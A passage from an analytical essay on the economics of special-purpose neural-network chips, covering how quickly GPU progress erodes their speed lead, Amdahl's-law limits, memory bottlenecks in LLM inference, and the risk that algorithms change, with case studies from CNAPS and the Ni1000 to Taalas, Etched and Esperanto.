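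In a separate analysis of sales from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI estimates that peak performance per dollar spent on AI chips grew by 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. That average includes TPUs and other special-purpose chips, but the result is nearly the same for Nvidia's general-purpose chips alone. After inflation, the GB300 in late 2025 offered 2.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100 did in early 2023, a gain of about 47 per cent a year.

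The table applies these rates to a chip with a planned tenfold lead and a three-year design.

| Rival | Improvement per year | Lead at launch | Years until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, single thread, 1996–2004 | 52% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| CPU, single thread, 2004–2012 | 21% | 5.6 | 9 |
| CPU improving at 8% | 8% | 7.9 | 27 |
| AI hardware, 16-bit speed | 36% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| AI chips, performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 49% | 3.0 | 2.8 |

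GPUs erode a special-purpose chip's lead in speed more slowly than CPUs did in the 1990s, but they erode its lead in performance per dollar nearly as fast. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows by 36 to 66 per cent a year, so the 2.8 years in the last row could be anything from about 1.5 to 4.5 years. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that performance per dollar doubled somewhat more slowly, every 2.1 years, for GPUs used in machine learning.

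Real GPUs roughly match the 36 per cent row. In Epoch AI's data, the H100 dates from September 2022 and can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, from August 2025, can do about 2,500 trillion. If engineers had started work in September 2022 on a chip ten times as fast as the H100 and launched it three years later, it would have been about four times as fast as the Blackwell Ultra.

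### Steps and schedules

The formula assumes that the rival improves smoothly, but GPUs improve in steps. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A special-purpose chip launched in early 2023 would have kept most of its lead for more than a year, after which the lead would have shrunk quickly.

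The largest steps come when the maker of a general-purpose chip adds circuits for neural arithmetic, as happened with MMX and with Nvidia's V100, released in June 2017. The V100 included tensor cores, which are units built to multiply matrices. On 16-bit numbers, its ordinary circuits were about 1.5 times as fast as those of the P100, released a year earlier, but with the tensor cores it was nearly six times as fast. At the long-run rate of 36 per cent a year, a gain of that size takes more than five years. The formula therefore understates the danger to neural chips, because general-purpose makers can take large steps in the same arithmetic that neural chips are built to speed up.

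New GPUs arrive more often than they used to. By Epoch AI's dates, Nvidia released the V100 in June 2017, the A100 in May 2020 and the H100 in September 2022, gaps of 35 and 28 months. Blackwell, the next generation, went on sale in the last quarter of 2024. Its successor, Vera Rubin, began shipping in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, about 21 months later. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes a plan for a new architecture every couple of years and an updated GPU family every year. If a neural chip took three years to design, Nvidia would, on that schedule, release one or two new architectures and about three yearly updates before the chip went on sale.

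Nvidia can afford this pace because its chips sell so well. Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle behind the rise of the CPU, in which sales paid for better chips, which then brought in more sales. GPUs now have a similar cycle. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter it announced in November 2026, and $20 billion of that came from Vera Rubin in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Thompson and Spanuth also warn that the cycle can reverse, with slower progress reducing sales and lower sales slowing progress further. There is no sign of that yet in Nvidia's figures.

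### How long a neural chip takes

Development times vary a good deal. Adaptive Solutions allowed one year for designing the CNAPS chip, but it shipped its first system about three years after its founding. Besides the circuits, it had to settle the overall design, develop a board and software, and deal with manufacturing delays. Google deployed its first TPU in 15 months. At that speed, the chip designed to be ten times faster than processors that double in speed every 18 months would launch with a lead of 5.6 times instead of 2.5, and the lead would last almost four years instead of two.

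The time between chip generations is a rougher measure. The table below uses Epoch AI's release dates for four makers of special-purpose neural chips.

| Maker | Earlier chip | Later chip | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU v3, May 2018 | TPU v4, May 2021 | 36 |
| Intel | Gaudi2, May 2022 | Gaudi3, September 2024 | 28 |
| Amazon | Trainium1, October 2022 | Trainium2, December 2024 | 26 |
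| Meta | MTIA v1, May 2023 | MTIA v2, April 2024 | 11 |

Designing a chip may well take longer than these gaps, because a company can start its next chip before it ships the current one. Some of the dates are announcements, and deliveries followed months later. Even so, apart from Meta, these companies did not replace their chips noticeably faster than Nvidia replaced its GPUs.

In 2016, Ceze and colleagues wrote that decades of investment in design software had not made hardware as quick to develop as software, especially for small teams. They judged that time-to-market and cost together made specialized chips prohibitive except in enormous markets. AI tools may change this. Google has used AlphaChip, a machine-learning program that arranges blocks of circuitry, on several generations of TPU. But engineers must also specify the chip and check its logic, and the factory then needs months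 to make it.

Public schedules do not show that AI had shortened the whole process by late 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new architecture, Feynman, in 2028, which is the same yearly schedule as before. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, because engineers may be using the time they save to design more complicated chips, and manufacturing may determine the schedule anyway.

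Faster design would not necessarily help the makers of neural chips either, since GPU designers can use the same tools. If AI halved both the neural chip's design time and the GPU's doubling time, the tenfold chip would take 18 months to design and GPU speed would double every nine. The neural chip would still be 2.5 times as fast at launch, but its lead would last 12 months instead of 24. GPU progress also depends on manufacturing, which design tools do not speed up directly, so the GPU's doubling time would probably fall by less than half, giving the neural chip a somewhat larger lead at launch.

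### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the neural chip as a single product with a fixed speed. But its designers can plan for a manufacturing process that will be ready by the launch date, so they share some of the progress that helps the rival. They can also release successors. Suppose a company launched a new chip every 12 months, each 2.5 times as fast as the rival at launch. If the rival's speed doubled every 18 months, the company's lead would fall to about 1.6 times before the next chip restored it. The company would have to pay for a new design every year, which it could afford only with large sales.

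Price can matter more than speed. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e has a little over a third of the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's newest GPUs of 2025, but in late 2025 it delivered about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI compares what Google pays its manufacturing partners for a TPU with what customers pay Nvidia for a GPU, which includes a much larger profit margin, so an outside buyer would see a smaller difference. That margin also lets a GPU maker cut prices at once, removing part of a neural chip's advantage without designing anything. Peak figures are also an imperfect guide, because the speed a customer gets depends on software, memory and the connections between chips.

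If customers have to wait 12 months after launch for usable programming tools, the chip's useful life also starts 12 months late. In the first example, the lead would have shrunk to about 1.6 times by then, with only a year left. Customers of Adaptive Solutions who wanted to program CNAPS in C had to wait much longer than 12 months for the company's library of functions.

Finally, S should be the speed-up of the customer's whole job, but chip makers usually quote the speed-up of the arithmetic. In 1991, for example, CNAPS did multiply-accumulates at least 100 times as fast as a workstation. If the rival doubled in speed every 20 months, that lead would have lasted about 11 years, until 2002 or so. But Hammerstrom says customers had stopped buying by 1996. By then the rival would have become only eight times as fast, and even if MMX had added another fourfold gain, CNAPS would still have been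 about three times as fast at the arithmetic. For whole jobs, such as the Photoshop filters, its lead had been far smaller from the start.

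## Why a fast chip may speed up only part of the job

Besides running a neural network, a speech recognizer of the early 1990s had to clean up the sound, pick out useful features, and search for the words that best fitted the network's output. A neural chip did not speed up those other steps.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that such leftover steps put a low ceiling on what parallel hardware can achieve. Suppose a job takes one hour on an ordinary processor, and a fraction p of that hour goes on work that a special chip does s times as fast. That work now takes p/s of an hour, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole job therefore runs

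1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Even if s were infinite, the speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − p).

Hammerstrom illustrates Amdahl's law with an invented speech-recognition program. If a neural chip runs 20 per cent of the program 1,000 times as fast, the whole program runs 1.25 times as fast. A more flexible chip at a similar price might run 80 per cent of the program only 20 times as fast, but the whole program would then run 4.17 times as fast.

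The table extends the example to other shares of the job. The last column uses the lead-time formula from the previous section, assuming a rival that doubles in speed every 18 months and ignoring design time.

| Share of the job the chip speeds up | Whole job, chip 20 times as fast | Whole job, chip 1,000 times as fast | Ceiling | Months until the rival matches the 1,000-fold chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
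| 20% | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 80% | 4.17 | 4.98 | 5 | 42 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 19.6 | 20 | 77 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 91 | 100 | 117 |

Hammerstrom's flexible chip would stay ahead of general-purpose processors for about 37 months. The specialized chip is 50 times faster than the flexible one at its own work, but it would stay ahead for only six months, so even a one-year design period would use up its lead. Someone who looked only at its thousandfold speedup would expect the lead to last 15 years.

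These lead times come from comparing an old computer that contains the chip with a new computer that does not. A customer could also move the chip's board into the new computer. If that computer were four times as fast as the old one, the chip would be only 250 times as fast as the computer at its share of the work, but the whole program would still run 1.25 times as fast with the board as without it. The board would therefore still be useful after six months, but its benefit would be about the same as that of waiting six months for a faster computer, which would speed up every other program by the same amount.

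Hammerstrom says that whether a 25 per cent gain is worth having depends on the price, and he thinks that for many commercial applications it did not justify the cost of a neural chip. He considers Intel's digital Ni1000 especially vulnerable on this point. It could process more than 10 billion connections a second, but it had one family of algorithms wired in, so it helped with an even smaller part of the customer's problem.

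### What the rest of the job consisted of

Hammerstrom's 20 per cent is hypothetical, but a group at UC Berkeley looked at real speech recognizers before designing its hardware. *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997) recounts that the group began by asking in 1991 whether networks with several million weights would be useful, and found that no hardware on the market was fast enough to answer the question. Most designs for neural machines at the time aimed for the highest possible speed on one training algorithm.

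The group found that speech recognizers spent a significant fraction of their time on work unrelated to neural networks, mainly processing the sound beforehand and searching for likely words afterwards. The report gives no percentage. The engineers called the problem "Amdahl's Law for Neurocomputing" and changed their plans because of it, borrowing the layout of older scientific supercomputers. Those machines paired a fast ordinary processor with a vector unit, a set of circuits that applies one instruction to a long list of numbers. The engineers added low-precision number formats, a fast connection to outside memory and instructions for neural arithmetic.

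The T0 chip had 750,000 transistors, less than a tenth as many as a CNAPS chip, and ran at 40 MHz. Its designers built more than 50 computer systems around it and gave them to researchers. UC Berkeley describes Intel's MMX as a clear application of the same principle, though that does not show Intel got the idea from Berkeley.

The Berkeley researchers wanted to try out many networks with 1 to 10 million weights, and adjusting those weights during training was their main bottleneck. Four T0 boards together made more than a billion weight updates a second. In Amdahl's terms, p, the share of the original running time that the chip could speed up, was close to 1 when the group trained a network and much lower when it used the finished network to recognize speech. A neural chip could therefore be well worth buying for a laboratory that trained networks, but not for a company that sold speech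 software.

Amdahl's formula also leaves out work that the chip itself creates, such as moving data to the chip and back. The CNAPS card for Photoshop, for example, spent only about half a second of its 7 seconds on multiply-accumulates. Even if it had done that arithmetic instantly, its speed-up over the Macintosh would have risen only from 13 to about 14.

### Peak speed and delivered speed

Even when a neural network is the whole job, a chip may spend much of its time on something other than arithmetic. Granado and Garda (1997) timed a 128-node CNAPS machine in *Prédiction des performances des machines parallèles spécialisées*, a French conference paper on predicting the speed of specialized parallel machines. The machine had a peak speed of 2,560 million connections a second, but it delivered 684 million, or 27 per cent of the peak, on NetTalk, the kind of network the machine's designers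 had in mind.

Part of the loss comes from the shape of the network. CNAPS gives each unit its own node, and NetTalk has 64 hidden units and 26 outputs, so at least half of the 128 nodes are idle. The machine must broadcast 203 inputs to the hidden layer and then 64 values to the output layer, which takes at least 267 clock cycles. The measured time of 0.021 milliseconds is about 420 cycles, and the rest was probably spent looking up activation functions and moving results.

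Granado and Garda also ran LeNet, an AT&T network that read handwritten digits and had about 98,000 connections. Most of its units look only at a small patch of the image, so neighbouring CNAPS nodes need different data. On LeNet, CNAPS processed 38.3 million connections a second, or 1.5 per cent of its peak. It took 2.57 milliseconds, against 12.3 for a Sun Sparc 10 workstation, so it was less than five times as fast. ANNA, an analog chip built for this type of network, took 1.2 milliseconds. Granado and Garda saw this as a good result for CNAPS, because it was programmable and still ran about half as fast as a dedicated circuit.

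To find the bottleneck, they wrote a formula for the machine's running time, which came within 5 per cent of the measured figure, and used it to test changes to the design. Increasing the number of nodes from 128 to 512 cut the predicted time only from 2.44 to 1.93 milliseconds. By Amdahl's law, this 1.26-fold speedup implies that about 28 per cent of the running time depended on the number of nodes. Two modest changes to the movement of data, doubling the width of the link between neighbours and improving the way each node stepped through memory, cut the predicted time to 1.92 milliseconds with only 128 nodes.

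General-purpose processors could easily close a speed gap of less than fivefold. In *Adéquation des micro-processeurs à la simulation en temps réel*, a study from about 1999, Gaborit, Granado and colleagues ran LeNet on a 266 MHz Pentium II in 2.13 milliseconds, slightly faster than CNAPS, using ordinary C code without MMX. The Sparc 10 came out in 1992 and the Pentium II in 1997, so the time to run LeNet had fallen almost sixfold in five years, halving about every two years. In a broader test, Pinti and Grossetie (1995) ran one fully specified neural benchmark on 15 processors and found a similar rate, with processors becoming 50 times as fast in ten years, or doubling in speed every 21 months.

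The Pentium's win over CNAPS depended on integer arithmetic. The floating-point version of LeNet took 24 milliseconds, more than ten times as long. Gaborit and colleagues also tried a network that compares images using a distance measure with a term for every pair of pixels. The Pentium II took 43 milliseconds, too slow to keep up with a video camera, while by their model CNAPS would take under 7. CNAPS also used only 5 watts, and they expected the coming microprocessors to need around 100. But they noted that a microprocessor could run the complete application, of which the network might be one part.

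### More steps to reach the same answer

Training brings another complication, because a machine can do each step quickly and need more steps. Thierry Cornu and Paolo Ienne called the relevant quantity "algorithmic efficiency". As Misra and Saha explain it, this measures how a machine's hardware limits affect the convergence of a particular type of network, meaning its progress towards a good set of weights. The real speed-up for training is then

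hardware speed-up × algorithmic efficiency

Low precision is one cause of lost efficiency. If a chip stores weights between −8 and 8 in 16 bits, neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart. The chip therefore rounds a change of 0.0001 to zero, leaving the weight unchanged. Late in training, when most changes are small, the network may learn slowly or stop learning. If a chip updates weights 50 times as fast as a workstation but needs 2.5 times as many passes through the data, its algorithmic efficiency is 0.4 and it trains the network 20 times as fast. The value of s in Amdahl's law is then 20. A chip that cannot reach an acceptable result has an efficiency of zero, however fast it updates weights.

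The loss varies with the network, and was probably small on NetTalk, which tolerated 16-bit integers well.

Ienne, Cornu and Gary Kuhn measured complete training times on two parallel machines in a 1996 test. The machines were mostly slower than a workstation or only moderately faster. They report in *Special-purpose digital hardware for neural networks* that training did converge well, after what they call a reasonable programming effort.

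Their result should carry some weight, because Ienne had helped design a neural processor and had no obvious reason to belittle such machines. The main problem was more likely the small size of the task than the machines' arithmetic, since convergence was good. A small network can spend a large share of each step on fixed overheads, as NetTalk did on CNAPS. The three researchers concluded that users should choose their problems carefully, and that support software and system integration were only beginning to reach the versatility many researchers would need.

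### How makers measured speed-ups

In *Neural Networks in FPGAs*, Omondi and Rajapakse (2002) complained about common but uninformative claims that a neural design ran so many times faster than "this PC or that workstation". Authors typically did not explain their choice of benchmark or specify the rival machine or its settings. They also compared a circuit running without overhead to a processor slowed by many layers of software. Omondi and Rajapakse saw some value in such results for one narrow application on hardware of about the same generation, but called their general worth "dubious".

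Tech Monitor reported a claim by the maker of CNAPS that the machine would speed up learning 1,000-fold, without naming the computer used for comparison. The company also said that CNAPS ran back-propagation more than 100 times as fast as a Cray 2 supercomputer. A Cray 2 could do at most about 1.9 billion floating-point operations a second. Back-propagation needs roughly six for each connection: one multiplication and one addition each to run the network, pass the error back and change the weight. At its peak, then, the Cray could have updated over 300 million connections a second, about a third of the rate the company quoted for CNAPS. To be 100 times slower, it must have been running at about 3 per cent of its peak or less. The claim may have been true of the program the company tested, but the result depends as much on that program as on the two machines.

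Omondi and Rajapakse argued that software carefully tuned for a microprocessor could be very fast, since these chips already ran above 1 GHz and executed several instructions per clock cycle. They considered signal processors even stronger rivals. They expected proper benchmarks to make neural networks on FPGAs hard to justify by speed alone, and recommended justifying them by cost, design time and flexibility instead. Their own case study compares the chip area and clock cycles of several ways of building a neural circuit, but includes no microprocessor.

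They also drew a practical lesson from Amdahl's law. Designers tended to concentrate on the highly parallel parts of a computation, which were the easiest to put on an FPGA, even though the parts with little parallelism mattered more. Some new FPGAs contained an ordinary processor core that could handle those parts. The Berkeley group had reached a similar conclusion with T0.

### Large language models

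The largest customers for neural hardware now run large language models. The neural network is most of that job, so the objection that it is only 20 per cent of a program is much weaker for them. But running the network requires both arithmetic and moving data, and a chip can speed up one without the other.

An Nvidia H100 GPU can do 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second at peak speed and read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. To produce one token for one user, a model with 70 billion weights, stored in one byte each, needs about 140 billion operations, which take the H100 0.14 milliseconds at peak speed. The chip must also read all 70 billion weights from memory, which takes 21 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle for more than 99 per cent of the time.

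Reading the user's prompt is much more efficient than generating the reply, because the GPU can process all the prompt's tokens together and use each weight many times after fetching it once. Serving many users at once also allows this reuse. SYNAPSE-1 relied on it in 1992, using each weight eight times per fetch. The H100 has to use each weight about 150 times per fetch to keep its arithmetic units busy.

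The table gives the result of this calculation for a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 500, assuming that the GPU reaches its peak speeds.

| | One user | 50 users at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the prompts | 0.28 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Time to write the answers | 10.4 seconds | 10.4 seconds |
| Share of peak arithmetic speed delivered | 3% | 72% |
| Speed-up from 10 times the arithmetic speed | 1.02 | 2.1 |
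| Speed-up from twice the memory speed | 1.95 | 1.3 |

With one user, a special-purpose chip with ten times the arithmetic speed of the H100 and the same memory would be 2 per cent faster. With 50 users it would be about twice as fast. The table overstates these gains because it leaves out the record of each conversation, which the GPU must keep in memory and reread for every new token. Fifty conversations of this length would not fit beside the weights in the 80 gigabytes of one H100, so an operator would have to spread the model over several GPUs, which would then spend time exchanging data.

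Many special-purpose chips use the same kind of stacked memory as Nvidia's GPUs, and extra multipliers do not help when the speed of that memory is the limit. Designers can put more memory on the chip, as Adaptive Solutions did with CNAPS, but then a large model needs many chips.

A neural chip also doesn't speed up some of the work around the model. An AI agent that writes software waits while a CPU compiles the code and runs the tests. If the model accounts for 60 per cent of the time such a task takes, an infinitely fast neural chip would make the whole task 2.5 times as fast.

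## Algorithm specificity: when the methods change before the chip pays off

A chip can keep its speed lead and still lose its customers if they stop using the algorithm it was designed for. The risk depends on how much of that algorithm the designers built into the circuits.

### What designers can fix in silicon

The table lists five choices, from the most specific to the least.

| What the designers fix | What would make the chip useless | Examples |
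|---|---|---|
| One model's weights | Users move to another model, or to a new version of the same one | Taalas HC1 |
| One network design | The models people want use a different design | Etched Sohu |
| One family of algorithms | Users turn to a family with a different basic step | Intel and Nestor's Ni1000, IBM's ZISC |
| One operation, usually matrix multiplication | Neural networks stop relying on that operation | SYNAPSE-1, Google's TPU |
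| One number format | Networks need a format that the chip cannot handle even by converting | CNAPS, with its 16-bit fixed-point numbers |

A chip that fixes something high in the table usually also fixes most of what is below it. For example, a chip with one language model's weights built in also depends on that model's design, on matrix multiplication and on the format of the weights.

A new number format alone rarely makes a chip useless. A chip with 8-bit multipliers can convert 4-bit weights to 8 bits and get the right answer, but its arithmetic runs no faster than before, while a rival with 4-bit multipliers speeds up.

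### The chance that a method lasts

If a method has a 20 per cent chance each year of being displaced by another, its chance of lasting t years is 0.8^t. A company that spends three years designing a chip for that method has about an even chance (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) of launching it while the method is still in use, and about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) of selling it for two full years before the method is displaced.

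| Chance of displacement each year | Still current at launch, after 3 years | Still current after 2 years of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.22 | 0.08 |

This risk comes on top of the shrinking speed lead. The tenfold-faster chip in the section on time-to-market kept its lead for 24 months after launch. With a 20 per cent annual risk, its method would have about a one in three chance of lasting from the start of design to the end of that lead. Shortening the design to 18 months would raise the chance that the method is still current at launch to 0.72 and extend the remaining lead to 42 months.

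*The Hardware Lottery*, by Sara Hooker, cites a rule from Jeff Dean of Google that new hardware pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. Hooker puts development at two to three years, so the method a chip is designed for has to last five or six years in all. For an even chance of that, the risk of the method being replaced must be no higher than about 11 to 13 per cent a year.

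The 20 per cent figure is an assumption, and the true risk differs greatly between the rows of the first table. Methods also don't usually disappear in a single year, because companies keep running old networks long after researchers lose interest in them.

### One model's weights: Taalas

Ljubisa Bajic and two colleagues from the AI-chip company Tenstorrent started Taalas in Toronto in 2023. In February 2026 they launched HC1, a chip that contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights.

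The factory writes the weights into the chip as mask ROM, a memory whose contents are permanently set by the pattern of the metal wiring. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Bajic says that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and also multiplies by it. Taalas keeps the method secret. Rewritable memory on the same chip holds the record of the conversation and any small set of extra weights a customer adds to adapt the model to a task. The chip covers 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area a factory can print in one piece, and its card uses about 200 watts.

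Taalas reports that its HC1 chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for one user. To match that, a GPU would have to read all 8 billion weights for each token. Even at half a byte per weight, that is 68 trillion bytes a second, about 20 times what the main memory of an H100 can deliver. *The path to ubiquitous AI* (Bajic) claims that the chip is nearly ten times as fast as its best rival, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas itself ran the tests of both HC1 and Nvidia's B200 GPU. The company also put the chip online, and Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, wrote that it answered so fast that a video would look like a screenshot.

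The claim about power is less secure, because 17,000 tokens a second is the speed for one user. *99.5k tps on a B200*, a demonstration on Modal's cloud, reports a total of 99,500 tokens a second from one B200 running the same model. A B200 uses up to about 1,000 watts, five times as much as an HC1 card. If the card's total output is little more than 17,000 tokens a second, the two are about equally efficient when the GPU is busy, and HC1's advantage is that each user gets an answer sooner. Bajic acknowledges that HC1's answers are also somewhat worse, because Taalas compressed the weights to 3 and 6 bits.

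Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when HC1 appeared. Willison guessed that Taalas needed a long lead time for each new model, but Bajic says the company can turn a model into a chip in two months. Only two layers of the metal wiring differ from one model to the next.

A two-month turnaround would improve the odds considerably. If users have an even chance of abandoning a given model each year, there is a one-in-eight chance that the model would still be in use after a three-year chip design. After two months the chance is 89 per cent, and after a further year of service it is 45 per cent. Paresh Kharya, a vice-president at Taalas, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as a reasonable volume of customized chips. In The Next Platform's view, major models were also coming out less often and users were growing attached to old ones.

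Although the wiring can be changed quickly, the rest of the design can become outdated. When Taalas began work, the industry had no standard for very short numbers, so the company built HC1 around its own 3-bit format. Its next generation, HC2, uses standard 4-bit floating point. Large models are also difficult because each chip would hold a different part of the model and need its own two layers of wiring. At the 20 billion weights per chip that Kharya expects of the next generation, DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would fill about 34 chips.

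Taalas describes HC1 as a "technology demonstrator". AMD, which makes CPUs and GPUs, announced in August 2026 that it would buy the company (AMD, 2026). It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions (박, 2026). AMD plans to build the technology into its future accelerators and to sell systems that combine it with GPUs. Taalas had spent only $30 million on its first product, so its investors did well. But it had offered HC1 only as a beta service, and the sale is not evidence that customers will keep buying chips built for a single model.

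### One network design: Etched

In June 2024 the Californian start-up Etched announced Sohu, a less specific chip that runs only transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer alternates layers of ordinary matrix arithmetic with layers of attention, in which each token collects information from the tokens before it. Customers can load the weights of any transformer, so a new one does not make the chip obsolete. Etched conceded that Sohu could not run the convolutional networks common in image recognition, or most other older designs.

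Etched claimed that eight of its chips could run a Llama model with 70 billion weights at more than 500,000 tokens a second, or 62,500 per chip. At 140 billion operations per token, each chip would have to do about 8,750 trillion operations a second, more than four times the peak speed of an H100 on 8-bit numbers. Eight chips with memory as fast as an H100's could read all the weights about 380 times a second, so each read would have to process around 1,300 tokens, which requires very large batches. Etched's figure is therefore a total across many users and isn't comparable to Taalas's 17,000 tokens a second for one user.

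Etched published this number before customers had the chip, so it was a forecast. Investors still backed the company, which reportedly raised about $500 million in January 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion.

Sohu's main risk is that language models move wholly or partly away from transformers. In 2025 Nvidia released several Nemotron models that replace most of the attention layers with Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of the input. A chip that runs only standard transformers cannot run those layers. Still, researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and it remains the dominant design. If it had faced a 20 per cent risk of being displaced each year, its chance of lasting nine years would have been only 13 per cent. The real risk may well be lower, although judging it from a design chosen because it lasted makes the risk look smaller than it is.

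### One family of algorithms: the Ni1000 and ZISC

Intel made the Ni1000 with the company Nestor. The chip ran radial-basis-function networks, which compare an input with stored examples instead of multiplying it by weights. Michael Glier and Mark Laird of Nestor described it with Leon Cooper, a physicist and Nestor's co-founder, in the 1995 Office of Naval Research issue.

The chip stored up to 1,024 examples, each a list of 256 numbers of 5 bits. When an input arrived, such as the image of a handwritten digit, 512 circuits each compared it with two of the examples, number by number, and added up the differences to get a distance for each example. Another unit used the distances to assign the input to one of 64 classes.

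The Ni1000 classified at least 32,000 inputs a second at 33 MHz while using 3 watts. Each input takes 262,144 comparisons, so the chip made about 8.4 billion comparisons a second. Each comparison is a subtraction and an addition, and counting these separately gives about 16.8 billion operations a second, close to the reported 16.5 billion. The editor of the issue expected the chip to recognize 5,000 to 10,000 handwritten characters a second, compared with about 30 for a scanner based on Intel's 486 processor.

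Few customers needed such speed. One manufacturer used the Ni1000 in a machine that read postal codes, and it was 99.7 per cent accurate in a first test on Canadian mail. The chip could in theory have classified 143,000 characters a second, but the machine handled 50,000 envelopes an hour, which required only about 83 characters a second for six-character Canadian codes. A 486 could classify 30 a second. Desktop processors of the 1990s could close that gap, a factor of less than three, in two or three years.

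A small processor on the Ni1000 ran the training, and users could load new training algorithms into its memory. But the chip's distance circuits could not do a multiply-accumulate, so it was of no use for the layered networks that became standard. Glier and his colleagues listed traffic monitoring as one of its six applications. In a test at a road junction, the chip detected vehicles with 92 per cent accuracy. An existing system reached up to 95 per cent in good conditions but did much worse at dusk and dawn. Traffic systems became Nestor's business, while the chip disappeared from the market.

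IBM's ZISC, short for "zero instruction set computer", compared inputs with examples in the same way on a smaller scale. The first version held 36 examples of up to 64 numbers each and could classify roughly 250,000 inputs a second. Users could chain chips to store more examples. After IBM lost interest, General Vision kept selling the design. In 2015 Intel announced Curie, a module with 128 similar units for wearable devices, and dropped it two years later.

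### Esperanto: the wrong balance

Esperanto Technologies hardwired none of these things into its chip, the ET-SoC-1, and still missed its market. The chip had 1,088 small programmable cores with added circuits for vector and matrix arithmetic. It could run several kinds of network and typically used only 25 watts.

When Esperanto started in 2014, the important commercial networks were convolutional ones that recognized objects in photographs, according to XPU.pub's *Esperanto Technologies Exits AI Chips*. The company had sample chips in 2021 and began production in 2023, by which time transformers had become the most important networks.

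The change hurt Esperanto because its designers had already fixed the balance between arithmetic and memory. A convolutional network slides a small set of weights across an image, one patch of neighbouring pixels at a time, so the chip can use each number many times after fetching it. A transformer has far more weights and compares tokens across a long text, so it needs much faster memory. The ET-SoC-1 could read 132 billion bytes a second from outside memory, a twenty-fifth of the H100's rate. With one-byte weights, a single user would get at most 10 tokens a second from a 13-billion-weight model and about 2 from a 70-billion-weight model.

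Slow memory was probably only part of the problem. Twenty-five of Esperanto's chips would match the memory speed of an H100, which can use 700 watts, for about the same power. But the customer would have to split each model among the 25 chips and connect them, while a GPU buyer could often use a single GPU.

The ET-SoC-1 also supported 8-bit integers, but not the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that language models were adopting. Esperanto planned a second chip with faster stacked memory, and with 64-bit arithmetic for scientific users. By then, Nvidia and AMD were cutting back on 64-bit arithmetic to make room for lower-precision formats. Esperanto had found few customers, and in 2025 it stopped making chips and sought a buyer or licensee for its technology.

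### The hardware lottery

Hardware influences which methods researchers choose. Hooker's essay introduces the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had back-propagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but most of the field did not accept deep networks as promising until about three decades after the main ideas appeared. Hooker largely blames CPUs, which had to fetch data through one narrow channel to memory. GPUs, developed for graphics, happened to suit matrix multiplication. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

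The hardware lottery makes it harder for a neural chip to succeed if it serves an unusual method. Most researchers test ideas on the processors they already have, so they refine the methods that run well on GPUs. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognizing objects seen from different angles. They run reasonably well on CPUs, but Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google found in 2019 that their speed drops sharply on GPUs and TPUs. A company that built a chip for capsule networks would need researchers who already used them, but few researchers would adopt them without such a chip.

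Chips for matrix multiplication benefit from the same effect. Researchers are unlikely to abandon the operation as long as methods that use it run well on GPUs, which lowers its annual risk of displacement in the first table.

The strength of the effect is hard to judge. Hooker admits that nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks may simply not have been good enough. The early neural chips also fit the argument poorly. Hooker writes that most of the working parallel machines at the time favoured logic programming, and includes the Ring Array Processor among them, though engineers in Berkeley built it for neural networks. CNAPS was far faster than the workstations of 1991, yet deep networks did not take off. A better explanation, also in the essay, is that the early chips had no shared software and no consumer market to pay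 for new versions.

### Is matrix multiplication a safe bet?

Makers of neural chips can reply that the operation their chips speed up has hardly changed in four decades. CNAPS and Google's TPU both speed up multiply-accumulates, and Hooker calls matrix multiplication a safe target for designers because it is here to stay. Forty years of use does suggest a low risk of displacement. A method with a 20 per cent annual risk of displacement would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of lasting 40 years, while one with a 2 per cent risk would have an almost even chance.

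However, a chip can lose most of its speed even when the operation stays the same. CNAPS, for example, ran at a far smaller share of its peak speed on LeNet than on NetTalk, because LeNet needed its data in a different order. Xu and colleagues write that matrix multiplication remains central to the networks of 2025, but that data movement increasingly determines how efficiently a chip runs. Recent changes in attention, language model structure and number formats have altered that movement.

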